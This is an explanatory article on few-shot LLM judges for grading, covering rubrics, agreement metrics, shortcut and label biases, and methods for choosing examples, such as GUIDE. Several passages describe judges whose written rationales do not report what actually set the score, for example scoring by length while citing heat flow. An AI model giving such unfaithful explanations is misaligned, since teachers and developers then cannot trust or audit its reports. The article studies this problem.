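# Few-shot LLM judges: do their rationales follow the rubric or superficial cues?

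## What a few-shot judge is given and what it returns

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. Developers use them to rank chatbots and to supply a reward signal for training new models, and schools and researchers use them to mark students' written answers. LLM judges are appealing because expert marking is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they miss good answers that are worded differently. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as an attempt to combine the scale of automatic measures with the detailed reasoning of experts.

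A judge is *few-shot* when its prompt also contains a few texts that have already been scored, usually by a person. A judge that gets only instructions is *zero-shot*. Many prompts ask for an explanation along with the score, called the *rationale*. Teachers and developers read the rationale when deciding whether to trust the score.

### The spoon question and its prompt

Suppose a science teacher asks a class why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one when both have been in the same room all day. The spoons are at the same temperature, and a hand is warmer than either. Heat flows from the hand into metal faster than into wood, so the metal spoon cools the skin more quickly and feels colder.

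The teacher marks with a *rubric*, a written standard that lists criteria and describes each score level. A *criterion* is one quality that receives its own score, and this rubric has two criteria.

| Criterion | Score | Description of the level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Same temperature | 0 | Does not say that the spoons have the same temperature, or says that the metal one is colder |
| | 1 | Says that both spoons have the same temperature |
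| B. Heat flow | 0 | Does not mention heat leaving the hand |
| | 1 | Says that heat passes from the hand into the spoon, but does not compare metal with wood |
| | 2 | Says that metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does |

The item is invented but closely resembles real ones. In *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected 16,572 German-language student answers to 112 science and mathematics questions, with a description for every score level. Most of the science answers have separate scores for answering the question, using the right concept and showing the right kind of reasoning. These scores correlate (0.785 between answering the question and using the concept), yet some students grasp the concept and still get the question wrong. Scoring by level is harder than ticking boxes because the descriptions of neighbouring levels often overlap, as they do in this dataset.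 In the invented item, an answer that earns 2 on criterion B also says that heat passes from hand to spoon, so the judge has to compare the levels.

A few-shot prompt for the spoon question has five parts:

- the instruction, for instance to score the answer on each criterion using only the rubric
- the rubric itself
- the graded examples
- the student's answer
- the output format, for instance a rationale of one or two sentences and then a whole number

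Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, put the instruction and the full rubric first, then the examples, and the student's answer last. Each of their examples holds an answer, an expert's score and a rationale. Here is one for the spoons:

> **Answer:** "The metal spoon is colder than the wooden one because metal pulls the heat out of your hand quicker than wood does."
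>
> **Scores:** A = 0, B = 2
>
> **Rationale:** "The answer claims that the metal spoon really is colder, so A is 0. It says that metal takes heat from the hand quicker than wood, so B is 2."

The example is useful because a student can meet only one of the two criteria, for instance by being right about the heat but wrong about the temperatures.

Not every few-shot judge gets examples this detailed. Chu and colleagues use between 4 and 16, all with rationales. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for judging with rubrics, defaults to three per criterion once a user supplies labelled data. It balances the examples across verdicts to avoid biasing the judge towards positive ones, and it leaves out the example rationales unless the user asks for them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) mostly tests a single example,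 scored by a model. Results from one of these set-ups may not carry over to another. How to choose the examples is a separate research problem.

A judge also does not necessarily use every part of its prompt. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubrics for 24 open-ended exam questions. Removing the criteria and level descriptions while keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 (an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that repeated gradings agree perfectly) and inflated the scores. Lin tested rubrics rather than graded examples, though an official answer is similar to a graded example with full marks.

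### One text or two, one score or several

The spoon judge scores one answer at a time, because a teacher needs a mark for each student. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, call this point-wise judging. In pair-wise judging, the prompt contains two texts and the model picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite work in which pair-wise verdicts match human verdicts more closely than scores do. However, a pair-wise judge may favour whichever text comes first. The usual remedy is to run the comparison again with the texts swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

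A separate choice is whether the judge returns one overall score, which Rao and Callison-Burch call holistic, or one score per criterion, which they call analytic. They prefer analytic scoring and send the model a fresh prompt for each criterion. Otherwise, a strong impression on one criterion can affect the score on the next, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a judge that has just marked a student down for thinking the metal spoon is colder might also score the student too low on heat flow.

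A total also doesn't show which criteria the points came from. A student with A = 1 and B = 1 and a student with A = 0 and B = 2 both get 2 out of 3, for different knowledge. A rationale for the total has to cover both decisions, and a reader can't easily tell which remark goes with which one. With a score per criterion, each rationale covers only one score.

### How the examples act on the score

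When the teacher adds the graded example to the prompt, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The model adapts its output to the examples only while they are in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the weights using a large set of labelled answers.

In slightly simplified notation, Chu and colleagues' formula for the prediction of such a judge is

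$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \; P(s \mid x, I, R, E)$$

The predicted score *ŝ* is the allowed score in *S* to which the model assigns the highest probability *P*, given the student's answer *x*, the instruction *I*, the rubric *R* and the graded examples *E*. For criterion B, the allowed scores are 0, 1 and 2. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge's score is 2.

Everything to the right of the bar can change those probabilities. The answer *x* contains the student's physics, but it also has a length, spelling and tone. The examples *E* show what separates a 1 from a 2, but they also have their own lengths and tones. The instruction may be to score by the rubric alone, but nothing in the formula ensures that the model does so.

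The formula assumes that the judge returns the most probable score. Many judges instead draw a score at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The same answer can then get a 2 on one run and a 1 on the next. Lail and Markham measured the effect on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the judge rates four responses and must give the best one the highest score. Without any graded example, their full-size judge was right 71.7% of the time on single draws and 81.5% when they averaged eight. Some of that gain arose because they counted ties as errors and averaging cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%.

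Graded examples usually help only a little. In the same study, adding a scored example raised accuracy by one or two points on single draws but did not improve the average of eight. On 819 yes-or-no decisions about university chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge went from 78.0% correct with no examples to 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. A smaller model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned reached 86.8%. *UDHRBench* (2026), which has judges decide whether responses align with human rights, reports mixed effects from four examples and attributes them more to a change in strictness than to better detection. Examples clearly change the scores, but it is hard to tell how from a small net gain.

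### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human ones. Accuracy is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. It overstates how good a judge is when most answers get the same score. For example, if nine in ten students earn 0 on criterion A, a judge that gives everyone 0 is 90% accurate.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

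$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the judge that always answers 0 gets a kappa of exactly 0. For ordered scores like criterion B's, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted version, which counts confusing 0 with 2 four times as heavily as confusing 1 with 2. The correction for chance can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a case with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

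Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do, regardless of the actual marks. If a teacher gives four answers 1, 1, 2 and 2 on criterion B and the judge gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1, the rank correlation is perfect and the accuracy is zero. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics side by side because a judge that is always too strict can still correlate highly with human graders. The choice of statistic also changes which judges pass. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 made the top tier once the test was kappa.

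People also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore compares its judge's kappa with the kappas between pairs of human experts. Sun and colleagues' physics annotators reached weighted kappas of about 0.7, so a physics judge at 0.7 would be doing roughly as well as a second teacher.

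All these statistics compare numbers with numbers. A judge could write nonsense beside every score and keep the same kappa.

### The rationale and the hidden reasoning

The output format determines whether a judge gives a rationale and whether it comes before or after the verdict. The template in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has the judge write feedback and then give a score from 0 to 4. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also puts the explanation first, followed by a true-or-false verdict. In Autorubric's format, the verdict comes first, followed by one or two sentences that cite the submission. A template in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls for only a score.

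The order of the rationale and the score matters because a language model generates text from left to right, with each word depending on the words before it. A rationale can therefore influence the score only if it comes first, in which case it is an extra term to the right of the bar in the formula. Even then it may have had no influence, since the model might have given a 2 whatever rationale it wrote.

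Reasoning models complicate this further because they are trained to generate working before the answer, and the user often sees only a summary of it or nothing. The rationale is the part of the output that the prompt requests and that a reader gets along with the score, so it does not include this hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading tool that the company is now phasing out, describes a grader that returns a number with a list of written steps, and a separate setting that controls how much effort a reasoning model spends. Anthropic's advice on building tests suggests having the judge think before it scores and then discarding the reasoning. A reasoning model may determine the score before it starts writing the visible rationale, even when the template puts the rationale first.

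Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict so that people can audit the judge. They also warn that these explanations are rationalizations after the fact and do not replace human review. A rationale can be plausible enough to convince a reader but still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what determined the score.

A new student writes, "Both spoons are the same temperature, but metal is a good conductor, so the heat leaves your hand faster than with wood." The judge gives the answer a 2 on criterion B, as the teacher would, and writes "the answer explains heat flow, so 2". But the score might have come from the word "conductor", the answer's similarity to an example that scored 2, or its confident tone. The judge could write the same rationale in any of these cases, so the rationale alone doesn't show whether the explanation earned the 2.

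## What a judge can learn from graded examples besides the rubric

In a small set of graded examples, some differences in length, vocabulary or tone will correlate with the scores by chance. The model can't determine from the scores alone which differences the grader had in mind.

### Four answers that fit two rules

Suppose the teacher puts these four graded answers to the spoon question in the prompt, scored on criterion B (heat flow).

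| Example | What the student writes | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metal carries heat away from the hand faster than wood, with a story about a bath tap | 92 | 2 |
| 2 | Wood slows the heat leaving the hand and metal doesn't, with an account of trying both spoons at home | 88 | 2 |
| 3 | Metal is a cold material | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | The metal spoon cooled down more in the drawer | 21 | 0 |

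The rubric reproduces the scores of all four examples, but so does a rule that gives a 2 to any answer of more than 50 words and a 0 to anything shorter. Adding more examples wouldn't help a judge distinguish the two rules if every good answer were still long and every bad one short, because forty such examples would fit both rules as well as four do.

The rules disagree on these two new answers:

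> **21 words:** "Both spoons are the same temperature, but metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood, so it feels colder."
>
> **91 words:** "Metal is a cold material and wood is a warm material. You can tell because when you go outside in winter a metal gate is freezing but a wooden fence is not so bad. People also build houses and furniture out of wood because it is cosy, and they make fridges out of metal because it is cold. In the kitchen the metal spoon has been lying in the drawer all day getting colder, and the wooden one stays the way it was. That is why the metal spoon feels colder."

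The short answer earns a 2 and the long one a 0 under the rubric, but the length rule reverses these scores.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts with the same ambiguity in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt held 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, and two features, such as sentiment and length, predicted every label equally well. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features disagreed. One of the models was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On film and restaurant reviews, its labels matched sentiment rather than length in 98.6% of these test cases. On online comments, where the intended feature was toxicity, its labels matched length in 54.1%.

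The examples fit both features equally well, so which one the model used depended on its existing preferences. On a question about spoons, a judge may well grade answers on heat flow rather than length, but the teacher can't tell from the four examples whether it does.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to write down the instruction behind the labels. One of the model's instructions applied only to comedies, and another just asked for an overall evaluation. Pairs of reviews that differed in a few words led to better instructions. But the rule a model writes down isn't necessarily the one it uses when it labels a text.

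### How often each score appears, and in what order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence on the effects of the mix and order of labels. They gave GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and had it label a new one as positive or negative. Reordering the examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

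They traced much of this to two biases. The model tended to predict the label that was most common among the examples and labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. When three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative, although half the test sentences were positive. The biases also appeared in fact-recall tasks, where the model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time.

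The effect on the probabilities was usually a simple shift towards one label. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new sentence with the string "N/A". With one positive and one negative example in the prompt, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on such an empty input. In the notation used earlier for a judge, the predicted score becomes

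$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \; \frac{P(s \mid x, I, R, E)}{P(s \mid \text{N/A}, I, R, E)}$$

If the model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the ratios are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction flips to negative. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 points. It doesn't carry over directly to the spoon rubric, because "N/A" is neither a positive nor a negative review, but it deserves a 0 as an answer about spoons. Dividing by the probabilities for "N/A" would make the judge less likely to give a 0, even though 0 is the correct score for "N/A".

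In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how the mix of labels in the graded examples affects an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The judge accepted or rejected a model's answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers changed the four graded examples but kept the answers fixed, using 200 from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. For comparison, two people labelled the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

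| "Yes" labels among the four examples | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7. With the other example sets, the two kinds of error were roughly equal. A developer who used the three-"yes" prompt would have greatly overestimated the video model.

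Only one set had three "yes" labels, and it also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between question types, too little to explain the jump. The other four-example sets gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the jump came from chance in which examples were selected. But the researchers didn't vary the order of examples within a set, so the position of the "yes" labels may have contributed as well as their number.

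I find the one-sidedness of the effect harder to explain.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so extra "no" examples only cancel that bias. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. The researchers did not record the probabilities that would reveal a bias, and they tested no mix of examples more uneven than three to one.

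If the teacher lists the spoon examples from 0 up to 2, the last score before the new answer is a 2, and Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that the judge will give too many 2s. This is an inference from labelling film reviews to marking answers, as there seem to be no comparable tests of example order in rubric scoring.

### Which scores appear at all

If a teacher picks four examples that all earned a 1 or a 2, the judge might avoid giving a 0, even though the rubric allows it. The evidence for this range effect is indirect.

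*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when judges saw a reference answer with a score attached, changing that score substantially shifted the distribution of their own scores. Reordering the rubric or renaming the score levels mattered less for most models. A scored reference answer is much like a single graded example, so this result doesn't show how examples with a range of scores would affect a judge.

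In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge marks an answer from 0 to 5, and some prompts include a low score from an earlier round of revision. Another prompt mentions the revision but gives no score, which separates the effect of the number from that of knowing the answer was revised. The study concludes that prior scores compromise the judge's independence. However, a judge has some reason to consider an earlier mark for the same work, and much less reason to let another student's mark affect the score.

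Lail and Markham came closer to a direct test by comparing a high-scoring example, a low-scoring one and both together. But their benchmark measures accuracy by whether the best response scores highest, so accuracy usually wouldn't change if an example raised every score by a point. In classroom grading, the same shift would give students marks that were a point too high.

### Whether the scores on the examples need to be right

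A graded example is meant to connect a kind of answer with a score. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that models made surprisingly little use of this connection. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either correct or random labels. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points.

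Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models apparently learned what sort of text to expect and which labels were available, and relied on their earlier training for the rest.

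If judges behave in the same way, a teacher could shuffle the scores among the examples and see little change. Examples could then improve a judge without teaching it the difference between a 1 and a 2. But models can already recognize a positive review, whereas the line between a 1 and a 2 on criterion B is specific to one teacher's rubric, so a judge may have to rely more on the examples to learn it.

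Later work found that larger models more closely follow the labels in their examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed those labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal. text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have been following the reversed labels.

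Training a model to follow instructions weakened this ability. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. Size is therefore only part of the explanation, and today's judges are generally instruction-trained.

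*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) finds that models do use the labels, especially those closest to the new text, but that examples can't fully override what the models learned in pre-training. Results for small models remain weak. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), predictions matched reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of film reviews, about what guessing would give. The study also reports that models adopted the reversed rule in 0% of cases, but its measure requires a prediction to match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with only two labels.

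None of these experiments had a model mark answers against a rubric. If the results carry over to that task, a larger judge can learn more from a teacher's careful marking but will also copy more of the teacher's mistakes. In the spoon example, a judge that follows the labels closely could still be using the length rule, because that rule also fits the labels perfectly.

### Features that accompany high scores

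Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted misleading features by adding a word or a neutral sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label and then to test texts with the opposite label. A model that relied on the meaning of the texts would ignore the addition.

The largest model, OPT-13B, normally labelled 96.0% of one set of film-review sentences correctly. With the planted sentence, its accuracy fell by 33.7 points, while that of the much smaller OPT-1.3B fell by 21.8. As a control, Tang and colleagues kept the planted text in the examples but tested the models on ordinary sentences. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points, which suggests that the additions hadn't simply made the prompts confusing.

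Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts. Their results support this on average, but not in every case. On product reviews, for example, the planted sentence lowered OPT-13B's score by 34.6 points and the smaller OPT-1.3B's by 49.8.

Writing style also worked as a shortcut when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. Style is a more realistic classroom cue than a planted sentence, since strong students often write more formally. In prompts with eight examples, planting the sentence in just one lowered accuracy more than planting it in half of them.

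Good examples don't necessarily cancel the effect of a bad one. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a model solved about 60% of school mathematics problems when given eight worked examples, and about 83% when given a single example known to lead to the right answer. Nobody could choose examples that way in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but the gap suggests that the other seven examples sometimes interfered.

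### What the model rationales teach

Si and colleagues found that adding rationales to the examples strongly affects which feature a model follows, and that this can help or hurt. In the experiment with online comments, they added a one-line explanation to each example, while the labels still fitted both toxicity and length. When the explanations mentioned length, text-davinci-002 went by length in 96.4% of the cases where the two conflicted, up from 54.1% without explanations. When they mentioned toxicity, it went by toxicity in 62.7%, up from 45.9%.

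A teacher who writes "a full and detailed explanation, so 2" beside both long spoon answers may unintentionally teach the judge to score by length. The explanation "Metal takes heat from the hand faster, so 2" points to the right feature, but the judge can imitate that sentence whatever it bases the score on.

Turpin and colleagues showed this kind of mismatch in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In their few-shot prompts, the correct multiple-choice option was always A. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. Similarly, a judge grading the spoon question could score by length but write about heat flow, as every example rationale does. The experiment used multiple-choice questions rather than grading, so applying its result to judges is also an inference.

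### Whether a detailed rubric settles the matter

A teacher could reply that the spoon judge also has the rubric in its prompt, which defines criterion B as being about heat, so it isn't guessing a rule from four examples. Most of the experiments above gave the model no such instruction.

When Si and colleagues told text-davinci-002 to judge toxicity and gave it a short definition, the share of conflicts in which its label followed toxicity rather than length rose from 45.9% to 66.8%. Its label matched length in the other 33.2%, but that figure probably overstates the influence of length. There were only two labels, so any mistake about whether a comment was toxic counted as following length. The model is also several years old, and newer ones may follow instructions much better.

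Ahmad and colleagues also gave their judge a written standard in the prompt, which defined three kinds of match between an answer and the reference and specified which to accept. Three "yes" examples still raised acceptance by about 30 points on NExT-QA. The standard was short and the judge was small, so a detailed rubric and a stronger model might do better. But Lin's results with exam questions suggest that a judge may not use the detail in a rubric.

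Teachers also tend to add examples where the rubric is unclear. If the descriptions of a 1 and a 2 overlap, the judge has to find the boundary elsewhere, most obviously in the examples. Even a rubric that excludes length as a criterion can leave the judge to work out how much explanation is enough for a 2.

A direct test would need two sets of examples, one in which the high-scoring answers are longer and one in which length and score are unrelated. The judge would mark the same new answers with each set, with and without the rubric, over several runs. If the rubric settles the ambiguity, switching sets should change the scores only when the rubric is absent. If switching sets doesn't change the scores even without the rubric, the rubric isn't why the model ignores length.

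## Choosing the examples and writing their rationales

Suppose the teacher has marked 150 answers to the spoon question by hand and has room for about eight of them in the prompt. The choice of examples matters because a judge can pick up on any feature the high-scoring ones happen to share, such as length. The teacher also has to decide whether to add rationales, who should write them, and whether to put them before or after the score.

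### Random, similar and misjudged answers

The simplest method is to draw the examples at random, but a small draw can miss a score level. If 15 of the 150 answers earned a 2 on criterion B, eight random examples have a 42% chance of including none of them. Some developers therefore pick examples from across the scale. The judge in *Taming Variability* (2025) scores short answers from 0 to 100, and its prompt includes a low, a middle and a high example to keep the scores from bunching.

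Another method is to choose the marked answers that most resemble each new answer as examples. Software converts every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the marked answers whose embeddings are closest to the new one's. Chu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it often did no better than random selection. When the judge scored teachers' answers about teaching mathematics, it matched the human score 52% of the time with similar examples and 59% with a fixed random set. The two methods tied on chemistry answers, and similar examples did slightly better on physics. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) compared the same two methods on a simpler task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Random examples did at least as well as similar ones with all three models.

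One likely reason is that similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar score. "Metal pulls heat out of your hand" and "metal pushes cold into your hand" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first earns a point for heat flow. Taking examples from the same question does seem to help. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites a comparison of seven ways to select examples for judging whether documents are relevant to a search query. The comparison's conclusion was to use many examples from the query being judged.

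A developer can also build examples from the judge's past mistakes. Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this in *ALLURE* with GPT-4, which marked other models' solutions to route-planning puzzles as right or wrong. A program checked each mark against the known solution and turned GPT-4's mistakes into examples with the correct mark. A person checked each example before it was added to GPT-4's later prompts. For instance, GPT-4 had rejected the route "1, Left, 2" when the expected solution was "1, 2", although "Left" only named the path between the points. After seeing a similar case from another puzzle, it accepted the answer.

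Several kinds of mistake GPT-4 had made involved superficial cues. It had accepted answers that merely repeated keywords from the puzzle and long arguments that reached the wrong conclusion. Removing the keyword cases from the examples hurt its performance more than removing any other group. For the spoon question, the teacher might find that the judge gave a 2 to the 91-word answer about cold metal. Adding that answer to the prompt with its correct score of 0 would contradict the rule that long answers earn a 2.

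With more examples, GPT-4's marking got worse at first and then recovered. The method is also easier to apply to puzzles than to essays, because a program can find the mistakes in puzzle answers, while a teacher would have to mark the essays again by hand.

### A pair of answers on either side of a boundary

Similar answers are more useful as examples when their scores differ. Chu and colleagues call two such answers a *boundary pair*. Here is one for criterion B:

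> **Score 1:** "Your hand is warm, so the heat goes out of it and into the metal spoon, and that is why the metal spoon feels cold."
>
> **Score 2:** "Your hand is warm, so the heat goes out of it faster into metal than wood, and that is why the metal spoon feels cold."

The second answer earns the extra point because it compares metal with wood. Both answers have 25 words and the same tone, so neither length nor tone can explain the different scores.

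The rationales can make this explicit. Chu and colleagues have a language model write them by asking why an answer deserves its score and not the scores next to it. For the lower scores, the model must also say what is missing. The spoon pair might get these rationales:

> **For the 1:** "The answer says that heat passes from the hand into the spoon, so it is more than a 0. It does not compare metal with wood, which a 2 requires."
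>
> **For the 2:** "The answer says that heat leaves the hand faster into metal than into wood. Without this comparison it would be a 1."

One pair doesn't exclude every wrong rule. Only the second answer contains the word "faster", so a judge that gave a 2 to any answer with that word would score both correctly. The teacher could exclude this rule by adding the example answer "The metal spoon cools down faster than the wooden one in the drawer", which earns a 0.

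### How GUIDE searches for a set of examples

There are about five trillion ways to choose 8 answers out of 150. Chu and colleagues' method, GUIDE (Grading Using Iteratively Designed Exemplars), automates the search.

GUIDE starts with a *candidate pool* of answers that people have scored. It keeps any rationales that experts have written for these answers, and a language model writes the rest. GUIDE then selects a set of examples in each of five rounds, and the model rewrites the rationales between rounds.

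To test a set, GUIDE puts it in the judge's prompt and has the judge score a separate group of human-marked answers, the *validation set*. This takes many model calls, so GUIDE tests only 32 sets per round. It creates many of its new sets by making small changes to the best one so far. If that set contains the spoon answer that scored 1, the *Contrastive-Add* operation adds the matching answer that scored 2. *Contrastive-Swap* replaces the first answer with the second, which keeps the set from growing.

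Both operations require the two scores to be one level apart and the embeddings to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Each embedding covers the rationale as well as the answer, so similar rationales can bring two answers above the threshold. GUIDE also tries changing single examples without looking for a pair, drawing completely random sets, and going back to the experts' own examples. This helps it avoid getting stuck on a set that small changes can't improve.

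A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* helps GUIDE decide which sets are worth testing. From the results so far, it predicts the quality of an untested set and how uncertain that prediction is. GUIDE then tests the set with the highest *expected improvement*:

$$EI = (\mu - g^{+})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - g^{+}}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the predicted quality, *σ* is its uncertainty and *g*⁺ is the best quality found so far. Φ and *φ* are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that quality is just accuracy and that the best set so far has reached 0.75. A set with a predicted accuracy of 0.76 and an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.011. For a set with a predicted accuracy of 0.74 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the expected improvement is 0.015. GUIDE would test the second set because it has a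 better chance of being much better than 0.75.

GUIDE's quality measure combines accuracy with rewards for small sets and for boundary pairs. GUIDE redraws the weights at random throughout the search, but never gives boundary pairs more than 15% of the total. At the end of a round, it keeps the set with the highest validation accuracy and uses boundary pairs only to break ties, so boundary pairs affect which sets GUIDE tries more than which set it keeps.

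The model is then given the correct score for every scored answer and rewrites the rationale to explain it, using the winning set as examples. The new rationales join the pool, so the same answer can appear with several explanations, and whichever works best can be used in the next round. After the last round, GUIDE uses the same winning set for every student. Chu and colleagues put the cost of the whole search at 5 to 8 dollars per question.

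### What the search improved

Chu and colleagues compared GUIDE with five other ways of choosing examples. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini with the same instructions and rubric. The physics answers came from 314 high-school students and had a yes-or-no score for each of 11 ideas, while the chemistry and teacher-education answers had scores from 0 to 2. The table gives the percentage of the judge's scores that exactly matched the human score.

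| How the examples were chosen | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75 | 58 | 59 |
| Most similar to the new answer | 78 | 58 | 52 |
| As different from each other as possible | 73 | 62 | 60 |
| Experts' examples, unchanged | 74 | 69 | 59 |
| BRIDGE | 90 | 76 | 66 |
| GUIDE | 92 | 80 | 71 |

The physics set came with no expert examples, so the 74% there appears to be a zero-shot result. Adding random examples hardly changed it.

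GUIDE outperformed the experts' examples by 11 points on chemistry and 12 on teacher education. Weighted kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.59 and from 0.54 to 0.67, respectively. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on boundary pairs. BRIDGE, an earlier method, also searches for a good set of examples and generates new ones, but it doesn't look for boundary pairs or require rationales to explain why the neighbouring scores are wrong. It achieved 7 of the 11 points on chemistry and 7 of the 12 on teacher education.

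GUIDE's new components therefore add between 2 and 5 points. The four chemistry tasks had only about 35 test answers each, so a lead of 4 points comes to about six scores. Chu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They mention ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, but don't report the results, so it is unclear whether the boundary pairs or the new kind of rationale produced the gain.

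Chu and colleagues also claim particularly strong gains on borderline cases. Their evidence is the *adjacent error rate*, the share of all scores that are wrong by exactly one level. Compared with the experts' examples, GUIDE reduced it from 31% to 20% on chemistry and from 37% to 28% on teacher education. However, nobody had identified which answers were borderline, and a judge can be one level off on an easy answer too. Errors of two levels were very rare, so the adjacent error rate is almost exactly 100% minus the accuracy and adds little to the accuracy figures.

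The published figures for physics also conflict. Scores are yes or no, so every error is an adjacent error, and accuracy and the adjacent error rate should add up to 100%. BRIDGE's are 90% and 19%. If the accuracy is right, GUIDE's error rate was 2 percentage points lower than BRIDGE's, not 11.

The claim about rubric adherence has the weakest support because Chu and colleagues didn't measure adherence separately. They inferred it from the higher agreement with human scores and the lower adjacent error rate. GUIDE keeps whichever examples raise that agreement. If the better students in a class also write longer answers, GUIDE could select examples that lead the judge to reward length.

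GUIDE also needs more marked answers than the term "few-shot" suggests. Chu and colleagues used four-fifths of each dataset for the pool and the validation set, or 130 to 250 marked answers per question, so a teacher with one class of thirty couldn't run the same search.

### How much other judges gain from examples

Most developers don't run a search like GUIDE's, and their gains are smaller. Rao and Callison-Burch's judge gained only 2.7 points from five examples on RiceChem, the dataset of university chemistry answers. Several of the yes-or-no decisions concern the same student's answer and so aren't independent, so Rao and Callison-Burch report the gain only as the result of one test and don't claim statistical significance.

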